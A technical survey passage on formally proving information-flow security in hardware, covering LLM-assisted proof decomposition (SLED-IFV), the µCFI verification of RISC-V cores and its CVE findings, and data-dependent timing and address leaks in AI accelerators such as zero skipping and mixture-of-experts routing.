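Designers can also make the proof easier. Dong and colleagues added a defence to BOOM that holds back data from speculative instructions until those instructions commit. They gave the buffer for the delayed data the same numbering as the reorder buffer, so that the proof does not depend on showing that instructions commit in order, which is hard. The proof succeeded for MegaBOOM in just under three hours.

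### Letting a language model choose the steps

Somebody still has to decide which block to summarise or which signals to relate. SLED-IFV, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, gives this decision to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It works as follows:

1. A control program builds the paired circuit and writes a decision sheet. The sheet lists the source, the sink, the assumptions, the available modules and signals, and the results of some short solver runs.
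2. The language model proposes a summary for one block, a relation between the copies, or both.
3. The model writes the files for the proof, along with some deliberately wrong versions for testing.
4. The control program checks the files. It rejects any that add an assumption, change the claim or simply restate it as the new relation.
5. A conventional model checker runs the proofs. If one fails, the control program returns the type of failure to the language model, which tries again.

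For a summary, the language model proposes a law C that describes a block M at its boundary. It also writes a stub M#, a replacement block whose outputs are free except that they must obey C. The model checker then has two things to prove, where P is the original claim:

M satisfies C

D with M# in place of M satisfies P

One example is a masked multiplier, which protects a secret by splitting it into two random-looking shares whose exclusive-or is the real value. The two copies of the circuit have different shares of the same operands, and the claim is that their recombined products are equal. The shares go through complicated non-linear logic, but the rest of the proof relies only on the recombined output being the product of the recombined inputs, so this becomes the law.

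For a relation, the model proposes a set I of equalities between control signals in the two copies. The model checker must prove P ∧ I on the real circuit without ever assuming I.

| Benchmark | Proposal | Time without it | Solver time with it | Planted leak found at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | Summary | 39.3 seconds | 0.84 seconds | 4 |
| Floating-point divider | Summary | 281 seconds | 7.1 seconds | 4 |
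| Masked adder from OpenTitan | Summary | 1,224 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 9 |
| Keccak hash step | Summary | 1,459 seconds | 59 seconds | 5 |
| PicoRV32 processor | Relation | 212 seconds | 57.7 seconds | 20 |
| Ibex processor | Relation | No result in 12 hours | 55.8 seconds | 13 |
| HMAC circuit, first claim | Relation | 502 seconds | 21.7 seconds | 87 |
| HMAC circuit, second claim | Relation | 8,020 seconds | 26.0 seconds | 87 |
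| Small cipher | Both | No result in 12 hours | 13.8 seconds | 7 |

The masked adder has the largest measured speedup, 603×. The measured times exclude the language model, which took about 25 seconds per attempt and usually needed one to four attempts. The small cipher's proof still timed out after 12 hours with only the summary or only the relation, which shows that the two barriers are separate.

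The divider is the closest of these to the arithmetic in an AI chip. It uses the Goldschmidt method, which repeatedly multiplies the numerator and denominator until the denominator is almost 1. The language model's summary leaves out the multiplication and gives only a minimum number of leading one bits that the denominator gains in each round.

On the first attempt, the language model chose the right kind of proposal in all nine cases but picked the wrong block or signals in three. It corrected all three after receiving feedback from the model checker. In another experiment, with the weaker model Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the list of available modules and signals from the decision sheet reduced correct choices from 24 to 13 out of 30.

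A wrong proposal wastes time but can't make a false claim provable. If the law C is false for the real block, the first proof fails. If C is true but too weak, the second proof fails because the stub can do things the real block never does. If both proofs succeed, the stub covers everything the real block can do, so the claim holds for all of the real block's behavior. Similarly, if the relation I is false, the proof of P ∧ I fails.

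This argument holds only if the stub allows everything that C allows. The language model writes the stub, and a stub stricter than C could hide a leak without affecting the proof that M satisfies C. The result therefore depends on the control program's checks as much as on the solver. Dong and colleagues' method avoids this dependence by comparing the real block directly with the stub for every input.

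Other researchers also use language models to suggest proof steps. *CIll* (2026) has a model propose helper facts after failed induction steps and leaves the checking to formal tools. It proved that the NERV and PicoRV32 processors comply with the RISC-V standard, excluding the multiplication and division extension. Leading model checkers had not managed to prove this. The proof covers correct function rather than information flow, but missing invariants are a similar obstacle in both.

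*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model divides a design into modules and proposes invariants for each. It also covers work in which a language model improves the model checker's search methods, and the checker then runs without the language model. The tool LLM-IFT instead uses a language model to find forbidden flows directly in the RTL. Dai and colleagues note that it has no formal proof behind it, so a clean result does not establish that the design has no forbidden flows.

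### Testing whether a proof is empty

A proof can be valid but empty if its assumptions keep the circuit from ever running. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the host from interrupting the dot-product unit, and so assumes that start rises only when done is 1. After reset, done is 0, so start never rises and the unit never runs. Even the skipping version then satisfies the claim. The assumptions don't contradict each other, because a circuit that stays idle forever meets them all.

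To catch this, the engineer can ask the model checker for an execution in which something useful happens. In this example, the engineer would ask for one execution per length in which done rises, for all four lengths, and another in which a second operation follows the first. If the model checker proves that one of these executions cannot occur, the assumptions are too strong.

To test the whole setup, including the comparator, the engineer adds a known leak to the circuit, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the model checker finds it. The leak should occur only during an operation. Suppose a bad assumption about the start signal keeps the unit idle. If the planted leak is a wire that always connects a weight to the done signal, the model checker will still find a counterexample, and the bad assumption will go unnoticed. If the planted leak instead makes the unit skip zero weights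 during an operation, the model checker will miss it, and the failed test will reveal the problem.

The model checker found the planted leak in all nine SLED-IFV benchmarks. In the HMAC circuit, the leak appeared only at step 87, so a search that stopped after 50 cycles would have missed it. Finding one planted leak doesn't show that the setup would catch every other leak, so it makes sense to plant several in different parts of the control logic.

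Summaries need a similar test. Dai and colleagues replace each law with one they know is false and require the model checker to refute it. If the false law passes, the test circuit is faulty. For example, it may hold the block in reset, so almost any law about its results is true.

An inductive proof can also be empty because its invariant is too weak to imply the security property. For example, "index is at most 3 in both copies" is an inductive invariant, since index has only two bits and the statement therefore holds at reset and after every tick, but it does not imply that the two counters are equal. *Sockeye* therefore adds a third check, after the reset and step checks, that the invariant implies the security property.

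### Bounded results and unproved parts

When a model checker runs out of time, it may report that the claim holds for a certain number of cycles, which is easy to mistake for a proof. For example, a dot-product unit for 1,024 elements might skip a weight only if it is the last one and is zero. Two executions with different weights would agree for more than 1,000 cycles before one finished early, so a search of 100 cycles would not find the flaw.

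SecIC3's results for the floating-point multiplier are of this kind, and its tables mark them as timeouts with the number of cycles covered. ConjunCT makes the same distinction, calling an instruction only potentially safe after the first phase. An example state that looked safe for six cycles might leak in the seventh, and it can then mislead the learning phase until someone repeats the first phase with a higher limit.

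A complete proof produces an invariant, which a second solver can check with three short queries: whether it holds at reset, whether every clock cycle preserves it, and whether it implies the claim. If a report contains only the word "passed", a reader should ask for the invariant or the number of cycles checked.

Finally, the proof's assumptions need checking. Black boxes and summaries are acceptable if they are always safe or have proofs of their own. Restrictions on the starting state also need care. For Ibex, Dinesh and colleagues had to rule out an impossible state in the load-store unit without excluding any reachable ones. Tracing the false counterexamples to this state and writing the restriction took a graduate student less than a day. Four of the eight FastPath results hold only under restrictions on use, such as a ban on shift instructions in the Featherweight unit.

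Dong and colleagues report that they could not complete an end-to-end proof on BOOM for a faster version of their speculation defence, which delays data only when the receiving instruction could leak them. They proved this version only on TinyBOOM, a cut-down processor with a four-entry reorder buffer. That proof took 12.5 hours and relies on additional handwritten assumptions.

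## A full worked case: proving that operands cannot steer a RISC-V processor

The published verification closest to the property in question is *µCFI* (Ceesay-Seitz, Solt and Razavi, 2024), which concerns four small processors. It set out to prove that an instruction's operands, the values it works on, cannot steer the processor except where the RISC-V instruction set allows it. The proofs use CellIFT, the cell-level taint logic described earlier, and cover the whole processor pipeline. According to the paper, earlier proofs with taint logic covered only individual modules and the signals at their boundaries.

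### One property for two kinds of flaw

Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues define microarchitectural control flow as the value of the program counter register in every clock cycle. This includes how many cycles each address stays in the register, as well as the instruction order that a programmer sees. µCFI allows an operand to influence this sequence only if the instruction set explicitly gives it a path to the program counter.

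In the following invented example, the instruction at address 0x80000008 is an addition, and each column shows a run with a different operand. Instructions are four bytes long, so the counter normally advances by 4.

| Cycle | Ordinary operand | Operand that causes a delay | Operand that redirects the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x80000004 | 0x80000004 | 0x80000004 |
| 2 | 0x80000008 | 0x80000008 | 0x80000008 |
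| 3 | 0x8000000C | 0x80000008 | 0x80001000 |
| 4 | 0x80000010 | 0x8000000C | 0x80001004 |

The second run executes the same instructions as the first, one cycle late. The third run continues at an address the programmer did not choose. Both program counters differ from the first run's in cycle 3, so a single check catches both flaws. The delay leaks information about the operand if it is secret, and the redirection lets an attacker who supplies the operand take over the program.

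In the notation used earlier, D is the processor core, S is one operand of one instruction, and O is the program counter in every cycle. A requires that no taint enter through the core's inputs. In their published code, Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues place no other restriction on the inputs by default, so the rest of the program and the replies from memory can be anything. For Kronos, one of the four cores, they also ran the proofs under three different sets of input assumptions.

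### Branches and CellDFT

An addition should never affect the program counter, but a branch has to. In a later talk, also called *µCFI*, Ceesay-Seitz, Solt and Razavi (2025) divide the instructions into three classes:

| Class | Example | What the instruction set allows | What the proof has to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | add | No influence on the program counter | Any influence, including on timing |
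| Branches, and instructions that can raise exceptions | beq | The operands decide which address comes next | An operand's value ending up in the program counter |
| Jumps to an address in a register | jalr | The operand supplies the address | Nothing for that operand |

CellIFT tracks every kind of influence, so it suits the first class but not the second, where it would report a violation for every correct branch. For example, the instruction "beq t1, t2, 20" compares two registers. If they are equal, the program jumps 20 bytes ahead; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. The comparison drives the select line of a multiplexer that chooses between these two addresses. The select line is tainted and the addresses differ, so CellIFT taints the program counter.

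For this class, Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues wrote CellDFT, a variant that tracks only data flows. For a multiplexer, this amounts to keeping the first part of the CellIFT rule and dropping the part about a tainted select line:

y_t = s ? b_t : a_t

With this rule, the correct branch leaves the program counter clean because both candidate addresses are clean. An attacker can still choose between these two fixed addresses, but only because the programmer provided that choice. If a faulty circuit copied the contents of t1 into the program counter, the attacker could send the program anywhere. CellDFT would report this fault because the tainted value would arrive through a data input.

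CellDFT also ignores timing, since a delay that depends on an operand travels through control paths. An instruction in the second class can therefore pass its proof even if it takes longer for some operands. This matters little for branches, because constant-time software must avoid branching on secrets anyway. It matters more for instructions such as loads, which are in the class only because a bad address can raise an exception.

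### Tainting one instruction at a time

Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues show that the simplest way to run the proof, tainting all register contents and checking the program counter after each instruction, can implicate the wrong instruction. Suppose an "addi" instruction, which adds a constant to a register, leaks its operand into circuitry that the next instruction uses. That next instruction is "csrrw", which writes to a control and status register, and the taint reaches the program counter only while csrrw runs. The check would attribute the leak to csrrw. Because the instruction set allows csrrw to influence the program counter, an engineer might dismiss the report and miss the flaw in addi.

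Finding the right instruction saves a lot of work. According to a study that Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues cite, verification takes more than half of the human effort in developing new hardware, and debugging is the largest part of verification, at 47 percent.

The method therefore taints the operands of only one instruction, called the instruction under verification. Other instructions may run before and after it, in any order, but their operands stay untainted. The model checker gets a separate task for each operand of each instruction, such as the second operand of XOR, so if the program counter becomes tainted, the engineer knows which operand tainted it.

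The difficulty is to apply the taint in exactly the right cycles. A pipeline may read a register one or more cycles after the instruction arrives, and may hold the value while it waits for something else. A program that analyses the RTL works out when the signal carrying the operand may have received a new value. It starts at that signal, s, and traces backwards with rules like these:

- If s is a wire from a, then new(s) = new(a).
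- If s is a register that stores a at every tick, then new(s) is the value of new(a) one cycle earlier.
- If s stores a only when an enable signal is 1, then new(s) is the value of enable ∧ new(a) one cycle earlier.
- If s is a multiplexer that passes a when c is 1 and b otherwise, then new(s) = (c ∧ new(a)) ∨ (¬c ∧ new(b)).

The result is a logical formula over the core's signals that determines when the model checker stops applying taint. A similar search finds the start condition, but it counts a value as new only if it comes from the register file, which holds the program's registers. Taint starts when this condition is true and the instruction is the one under verification. In the secure versions of Ibex, the start condition also requires the data-independent timing mode to be on, so the proof does not cover programs that leave it off.

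### Declassifying results

An addition can legitimately influence the program counter if a later branch tests its result. The model checker covers every possible program, including those that branch on the result, so almost no instruction would pass without an exception for this.

Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues declassify two paths: write-back, which stores an instruction's result in the register file, and forwarding, a shortcut in many pipelines that passes a result directly to the next instruction before write-back has finished. The proof clears the taint on these two paths only. If the addition influences a later instruction in any other way, for instance by leaving state behind in a shared multiplier, the taint remains.

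This is safe because the next instruction has its own proof. Suppose a program adds two secret numbers and multiplies the sum by a third. The proof for the addition covers the secrets until the sum leaves by write-back or forwarding. In the proof for the multiplication, the sum is an operand and is therefore tainted, whichever path it arrived by. If both proofs succeed, the two instructions together don't leak the secrets through timing. If the program instead branches on the sum, the secrets affect the program counter, but the fault lies in the software. The guarantee for each instruction is that it never influences the program counter, for itself or any later instruction, through a path the instruction set doesn't specify.

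A declassified path could hide a flaw if it led straight to the program counter. The tool therefore traces every wire leaving a declassified signal and checks that, before the program counter, it reaches either another declassified signal or a point where the proof can taint the value again. The tool uses the same search to look for forwarding multiplexers, which choose between a value from the register file and a forwarded one.

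### The work needed for a new core

The engineer has to tag about six signals by name. According to the published code, a configuration file can identify signals such as the instruction word, the register address, register reads and writes, the forwarding outputs and the program counter. Scripts generate most of the remaining setup.

Pipelines often contain several copies of the program counter, one per stage. The engineer should choose the one in the execution stage, because the "auipc" instruction reads that copy and adds a constant to it. Any program can be extended with an auipc, so any disturbance an instruction causes to the control flow will show up in that copy.

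The engineer still has to adapt a template for the properties by hand and choose the correct cycle for the proof to sample the instruction word. In Kronos, the search found an extra forwarding path in front of the register reads, which had to be added to the configuration before a second run. For Ibex, the engineer also has to replace some auto-generated signal names by hand. The team used Cadence's commercial model checker Jasper, whose licence prevents them from publishing its commands, but other model checkers that accept the same property language can run the proofs.

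### Results for the four cores

All four processors are of the kind used in microcontrollers, and they execute instructions in program order. The 2025 talk by Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues gives these results:

| Core | State bits | Instructions proved | Vulnerable instructions | Time to prove, CellIFT / CellDFT | Time to find a violation, CellIFT / CellDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PicoRV32 | 3,200 | 38 | 3, already documented | 17 hours / 8 minutes | 1 hour / 8 minutes |
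| Kronos | 2,000 | 25 | 8 | 16 minutes / 30 seconds | 37 seconds / 15 seconds |
| Ibex | 2,500 | 27 | 14 | 9 hours / 10 minutes | 2 hours / 3 minutes |
| SCARV | 2,300 | 38, plus all cryptographic instructions | 3, already known | 14.5 hours / 50 minutes | 11 minutes / 34 minutes |

The proofs hold for any number of cycles and for programs of any length, unlike the bounded results described earlier. In some cases the team sped them up with helper invariants stating that certain registers never become tainted. The CellDFT proofs were much faster but give a weaker guarantee.

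The SCARV result is useful to people who write encryption software. RISC-V's Zkt extension lets a processor's maker declare that certain instructions take constant time. As the project summary *µCFI* (2024) points out, testing can't guarantee this, so the declaration is reliable only if a proof supports it. SCARV now has such a proof for its cryptographic instructions.

The vulnerable column counts instructions, so one flaw can account for several of them. The Ibex figures come from a customised configuration, so they don't describe every chip that contains Ibex.

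### The five new flaws

The team found five previously unknown flaws, four of which have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The paper is inconsistent about where they are. Its abstract places three in Ibex, while its list of contributions places three in Kronos and two in Ibex. The itemised lists in the talk and the project summary support the second version:

| Core | Flaw | CVE entry |
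|---|---|---|
| Kronos | An addi instruction can redirect the program | CVE-2023-51973 |
| Kronos | Jumps and branches can read a register that belongs to an older instruction | CVE-2024-44927 |
| Kronos | Execution time depends on operands | CVE-2023-51974 |
| Ibex | An interrupted multiplication leaks its operands | CVE-2024-28365 |
| Ibex | Branches can redirect the program, in a customised configuration | None |

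The addi flaw lets data alter control flow through an instruction that, according to the instruction set, should have no influence over what runs next. A program might use addi to add 4 to a length received from the network, and the programmer would have no reason to see danger there. On Kronos, whoever sent that length could influence the address at which the program continues. Software defences against hijacking usually guard jumps and function returns, so they would not check an addition.

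The second Kronos flaw leaves even carefully written programs vulnerable. Suppose a program checks that a register holds a permitted address and then jumps to it. If the processor instead takes the address from a register that an earlier instruction used, the program has checked the wrong value. An attacker who controls that second register can choose the destination.

### A multiplication that leaves data behind

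The Ibex multiplication flaw affects every configuration of the core, which is part of OpenTitan. It takes five steps:

1. The processor starts a MULH instruction, which computes the upper half of a product over several cycles.
2. An error response arrives from memory, although the processor had not requested anything.
3. The processor aborts the MULH, but the multiplier's internal state machine probably does not reset.
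4. A later MUL instruction, which computes the lower half of a product, starts with the multiplier in this leftover state.
5. The MUL returns a wrong result that depends on the operands of the aborted MULH.

Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues classify the flaw as both a leak of register data and a violation of constant time. The wrong result leaves the multiplier by write-back, a declassified path, so the proof stops tracking it there. A µCFI proof would therefore have missed the flaw if the leftover data had affected only the result and not the timing.

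lowRISC's *Issues*, the public bug list of the organisation that maintains Ibex, dates the report to 29 February 2024, and the developers have since fixed the flaw. Ibex's documentation had promised more than the core delivered. According to Ibex's *Security Features*, execution times should not depend on input data when the data-independent timing mode is on. The mode deals with the known causes of variable timing, but not with data left behind after an error.

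Ibex had already gone through extensive verification, and Kronos through fuzz testing, which runs large numbers of random programs. Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues say that earlier methods for proving constant time either needed engineers to supply design conditions and candidate invariants by hand, or could not check how secure and insecure instructions affect each other. The multiplication flaw involves two instructions, so a method that examined each one separately could easily miss it. It also needs an error response that a correctly working memory would never send, so any proof that assumed such a memory would have excluded it. The flaw in OpenTitan's crossbar, described earlier, also began with an unrequested reply, and in both cases the proof found the problem because it allowed the surrounding hardware to behave incorrectly.

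### Wider properties and larger cores

µCFI compares only the program counter. If an attacker's number determines which memory address a load reads, µCFI has no objection as long as the program counter is unaffected. That is reasonable for a processor, where programs constantly compute addresses from data, but a proof about an AI chip's control state would have to add the addresses to the sink. Parts of a real system also lie outside the claim. Ibex's documentation warns that its optional instruction cache can make timing vary, recommends turning off its experimental branch prediction where timing matters, and extends the promise of data independence to power consumption, which no RTL proof can check.

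Ceesay-Seitz has since worked on a broader method called VerIFI. Tessolve's speaker profile, *Katharina Ceesay-Seitz*, describes the property it checks as information-flow integrity, which specifies where each piece of information may go among all the software-visible registers and other state. A result that contains another instruction's operands would violate this property even if the timing never changed. On Kronos and Ibex, VerIFI confirmed the known flaws and found two more, so the cores still had information-flow flaws after passing one information-flow proof.

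The largest of the four µCFI cores has less than 1 percent as much state as BOOM, an out-of-order core. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) notes that most methods for proving that speculation leaks no secrets work well on in-order cores but time out on out-of-order ones. An out-of-order core also has many instructions in flight at once and many more paths between them, so an engineer applying µCFI would have to decide again which paths to declassify and which copy of the program counter to watch. Ceesay-Seitz and colleagues claim reusability only for in-order designs.

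The closest proof on a large core is Dong and colleagues' proof for MegaBOOM, but it concerns speculation and, unlike µCFI, doesn't classify individual instructions. *Milesan* is a testing tool that uses the same sink as µCFI and takes less effort. It simulates a processor with taint logic and reports taint that reaches the program counter when the instruction set doesn't allow it. Using randomly generated miniature operating systems as test programs, it found new constant-time violations and speculative leaks across five RISC-V processors, and rediscovered known ones 4.5 times as fast as earlier work.

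## Finding and limiting data-dependent control in AI chips

An AI accelerator has no single program counter to watch, so the engineer first has to find every place where data could reach a control signal. The candidate sinks listed earlier, such as fetch addresses, loop counters and transfer lengths, are a good starting point:

1. Trace backwards from each sink to everything that can change it.
2. Mark the inputs that come from prompts, weights, training data or earlier results.
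3. Find out whether the decision lies in the hardware, in a kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the accelerator) or in software on the host.
4. Remove the dependence, fix its duration, or permit it and bound its effect.
5. Write that choice into the claim and prove that no other data reach the sink.

The designer of the skipping dot-product unit could remove the zero test, delay the "done" signal until the fourth cycle, or allow "done" to depend on the number of non-zero weights.

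The third step determines where the fix belongs. If a kernel branches on a prompt, the kernel has to change, because a correct chip has to follow the branch. If the host ends a job early because of the model's answer, the fix belongs in the host software.

### Dense layers and GuardNN's argument

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is dense matrix multiplication, which is the easiest case because the loop bounds and addresses follow from the shapes of the matrices, and the host knows those in advance. For example, multiplying a 512 by 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 8.6 billion multiplications. A grid of 256 by 256 cells, like the one in Google's first TPU, needs at least 131,072 cycles to do them, whatever values the matrices contain.

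Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, built a security design on this regularity. Their accelerator decrypts a customer's weights and inputs on the chip and encrypts everything it writes to outside memory. An untrusted host chooses the instructions and can see when each one finishes and which memory addresses the chip uses. Encryption alone would not be enough if this timing or these addresses depended on the inputs or weights. Hua and colleagues argue that they do not, provided that the accelerator does no dynamic pruning, meaning that it never skips work because of the values it processes.

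This is an informal argument about how such accelerators work. The experiments in *GuardNN* check that a prototype functions and measure its speed, which fell by at most 3.1 percent. To turn the argument into a proof, an engineer could state this claim:

- S: the decrypted weights and inputs
- O: the addresses and read or write signals on the memory bus, and the signal that marks each instruction as finished
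- A: both executions receive the same instructions, and memory replies after the same delays

The instructions are otherwise unrestricted, so the proof would cover a malicious host. The encrypted data on the bus differ between the two copies, so they can't be part of O, and their secrecy depends on the encryption.

The proof would also have to cover every arithmetic unit, because the time a unit takes can depend on its data. Some dividers, for example, finish early for certain operands, and softmax, a standard step in language models, divides by a sum. Table lookups can also depend on data. Recommendation models such as DLRM, one of the *GuardNN* benchmarks, use user and item numbers to pick rows from large tables, so the memory addresses they read normally depend on the input.

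Even a perfectly regular access pattern reveals which model is running. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack on an accelerator with encrypted memory that used memory accesses alone to narrow the structure of AlexNet, an image classifier, to 24 candidates. *GuardNN* treats the structure as public, so recovering it doesn't contradict *GuardNN*'s claim. The attack also recovered the ratios of weights to biases, because the accelerator did not store zero outputs. The weights therefore affected control, so an attempt to prove the claim above for this accelerator would have failed.

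### Chips with a schedule fixed in advance

The argument fits Google's first TPU well because the chip has regular timing and no hardware for sparse matrices. Hua and colleagues note that it has only about a dozen instructions, five of them important, so there are few cases to check. A proof would still have to show that its stalls don't depend on the data's values.

Groq's chips go further and remove the stalls. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, describe the Tensor Streaming Processor, which has no caches, no hardware schedulers and no arbiters, the circuits that decide who may use a shared wire. A compiler chooses the exact cycle and place of every operation. Values move across the chip by one unit, or slice, per cycle, and a value reaches its destination correctly only if

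issue cycle of producer + cycles to produce the result + 1 + slices travelled = issue cycle of consumer + cycles before it reads its operands.

Suppose the producer starts in cycle 10, needs 4 cycles, and is 3 slices away. The value arrives in cycle 18. A consumer that reads its operands 2 cycles after it starts must therefore start in cycle 16. The compiler knows all these numbers before the program runs, and none of them is a weight or an activation.

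On this chip, a delay that depends on data also makes the results wrong. If a multiplier took one extra cycle for some operands, the consumer would read whatever was on the wire in cycle 18 and compute a wrong answer. On a chip with valid and ready signals, the consumer would wait and the answer would be right, so ordinary correctness tests would miss the delay. The disadvantage of Groq's approach is that the hardware doesn't detect scheduling mistakes, so a badly compiled program returns wrong numbers without an error. Such a program may still satisfy noninterference, because the mistake happens in the same cycle whatever the data are.

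Nvidia has since bought Groq's assets and now offers a successor, the Groq 3. According to ServeTheHome's report on its Hot Chips presentation (2026), the chip is fully deterministic and has no branching. XPU.pub also says that Groq's architecture has no branch unit. These descriptions make the chip a promising candidate for a proof, but they don't prove that untrusted data cannot alter its control flow. The claim to be proved would also have to cover memory addresses, since a chip's timing can stay fixed while a computed index selects the word it reads. In 2025, Islam and colleagues listed Groq's processors among those that security research had not yet explored. *TauLang* describes RTL for a similar machine, which was used to validate a simulator but is also the kind of input a model checker needs.

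The system around the chip is less predictable. NVIDIA pairs racks of 256 Groq 3 chips with GPUs. For each new token, the GPUs handle attention, the step that relates the token to earlier text, and the Groq chips run most of the remaining layers, including the "expert" subnetworks. Software called Dynamo passes intermediate results between them and routes requests by how quickly each needs an answer. The choice of expert must enter the fixed schedule somewhere, whether as an address, a choice between programs or a message from a GPU. A claim about the whole system must also cover that point.

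### Where AI workloads depend on data

The table lists the main exceptions to a fixed schedule and where each usually occurs. These locations can differ between chips. For example, the host usually determines when to stop generating text, but a chip whose sequencers can branch could do this in hardware.

| Dependence | What data can change | Where the decision usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero skipping and dynamic sparsity | Number of cycles, and sometimes addresses | Hardware |
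| Gather operations and embedding lookups | Memory addresses | Kernel, with hardware forming the address |
| Expert routing | Which weights the chip reads, and how much work each unit gets | Kernel, plus host software if the experts are on several chips |
| Overflow checks in training | Whether a weight update runs | Kernel or host software |
| Stop tokens | Number of generation steps | Host software |
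| Speculative decoding | Number of tokens accepted per round | Host software |

### Zero skipping

Designers have long saved time by skipping work on zeros. *SparCE* (2017) proposed an addition to ordinary processors that records which registers hold zero and moves the program counter past instructions that zeros make redundant. Such a processor would violate µCFI unless its instruction set explicitly allowed the skip. *Leaky Nets* (2021) used the timing of a zero-skipping network to tell zero inputs from non-zero ones, and so recovered simple images of handwritten digits. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) showed that an attacker can also craft inputs that increase the latency of a sparsity-optimised accelerator by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59.

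More recently, in *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) studied services that add a private record to each request before running a model. They measured response times on Intel's AVX and AMX units and on Nvidia's A100 GPU, and trained a classifier to guess the private value from those times. When that value was one of ten surgical procedures, the classifier was right about 61 percent of the time on the Intel units and 70 percent on the A100, compared with 10 percent for uniform random guessing. The largest network in their test of model size had only about a million parameters, so the results provide little evidence about large language models.

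Asher and colleagues attribute the differences to zero skipping in the hardware. They infer this from timing and energy measurements, since neither company publishes the RTL. The lower energy use on zeros is weak evidence of skipping, because wires that stay at 0 use less power even when a circuit skips nothing. The timing differences are stronger evidence that data affect the running time, but an end-to-end measurement can't show whether a circuit or a kernel causes them. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

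Disabling zero skipping would remove the dependence, but Asher and colleagues estimate that it would double the latency. They propose instead that the service hold every response until the longest inference would have finished, so that all responses take the same time. This increased latency by 7.24 percent on average in tests on medical records where 80 to 90 percent of the values were zero.

These two figures suggest that the limit is too low for some inputs. If a run without any zero skipping takes twice as long, a limit only a few percent above the average can't cover an input with very few zeros. The limit probably reflects the slowest case in the test data, and somebody who submits unusual inputs could exceed it. A reliable limit needs a proof that every permitted job finishes within W cycles, which is an ordinary property of one execution. Even then, the delay hides only the completion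 time, not the pattern of memory accesses.

Random delays are a poor substitute for a fixed delay because an attacker can average out the noise. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the error to about a tenth of that in a single measurement. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) reports breaking six published defences for encrypted accelerators, most of which add noise or dummy memory accesses, with at most 60,000 runs. Its own defence adds noise and also compresses the data. This may confuse an attacker, but compression creates a new flow from the data to the length of memory transfers, so the design would fail a noninterference proof.

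Some forms of sparsity are easier to handle. If the compiler knows which weights are zero, it can leave out their multiplications, and the schedule is the same for every input. The weights then influence control through the compiler, so the owner of secret weights has to permit that information flow. A stricter format allows exactly two non-zero weights in every group of four. The number of multiplications is then the same whatever the weights are, and a multiplexer can select the matching activations without affecting a counter or an address.

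### Lookups

A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a row of numbers from an embedding table. The token's number determines the row's address, so anyone who can watch these addresses can read the prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, one address can reveal log₂(201,088), or about 17.6 bits, enough to identify the token.

The kernel could remove the dependence by reading the whole table for every lookup and using a multiplexer to keep the right row. For this vocabulary, it would read 201,088 rows to obtain one. The host could also do the lookup and send only the finished rows, which protects the accelerator's address bus but moves the dependence to the host's memory accesses. A third option is to keep the table in on-chip memory that no other customer can observe, and leave those addresses out of a confidentiality claim.

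An integrity claim is easier to satisfy, because the operator may not mind which row a token selects as long as the address stays inside the table. The engineer can permit the flow and prove a bound on it:

table start ≤ address < table start + number of rows × row size.

This bound also applies to a single execution. The proof must cover every value the index register can hold, including token numbers outside the vocabulary and sums that wrap around. On a chip like Trainium, which can generate transfer descriptors while a program runs, the check would have to come after the chip generates a descriptor and before the DMA engine uses it.

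### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the model's expert subnetworks. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) describes how the router multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix, turns the results into probabilities and selects the k most probable experts. These steps are ordinary datapath arithmetic until the kernel uses the selection to decide which weights to load.

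The model Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts for each token in each layer. There are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs, and log₂ 28 is about 4.8. Permitting the selection to affect control therefore reveals up to 4.8 bits per token per layer. For integrity, it lets whoever wrote the prompt influence which of 28 pairs of weight blocks the chip reads. The same calculation for two other models, with selection sizes from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), gives much larger numbers:

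| Model | Experts selected | Possible selections | Bits per token per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 28 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4,426,165,368 | 32.0 |

A small limit on each layer can still permit a large total. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, calculate that expert selections across the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b can carry at most 363 bits per token. From the selections the model actually makes, they estimate an upper limit of 206 bits, still far more than the 17.6 bits needed to identify a token. A network they trained to reconstruct text from the expert selections alone recovered 91.2 percent of tokens in sequences of 32. The network had exact selections from all 24 layers and had trained on the same model, so an attacker with partial or noisy measurements would probably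 do worse. Even so, an operator who permits this flow should assume that it can reveal the text.

Other researchers have shown that a model's selection of experts can leak. *MoEcho* (2025) describes four ways to observe the experts' load or order through shared resources on processors and GPUs. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used the power gating of Intel's AMX unit to tell which of two experts of different sizes had run. Both studied conventional processors or GPUs, so they don't show how much a dedicated accelerator would reveal.

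The most direct way to remove the dependence is to run every expert on every token and discard the results that the router didn't select. This takes four times as much expert computation for Mixtral and eight times as much for the other two models. Giving every expert a fixed number of places takes less computation. If 64 tokens each go to 2 of 8 experts, there are 128 assignments, or 16 per expert on average. If every expert always processes 20 places, some of them empty, the chip processes 160 places, 25 percent more than the 128 it needs.

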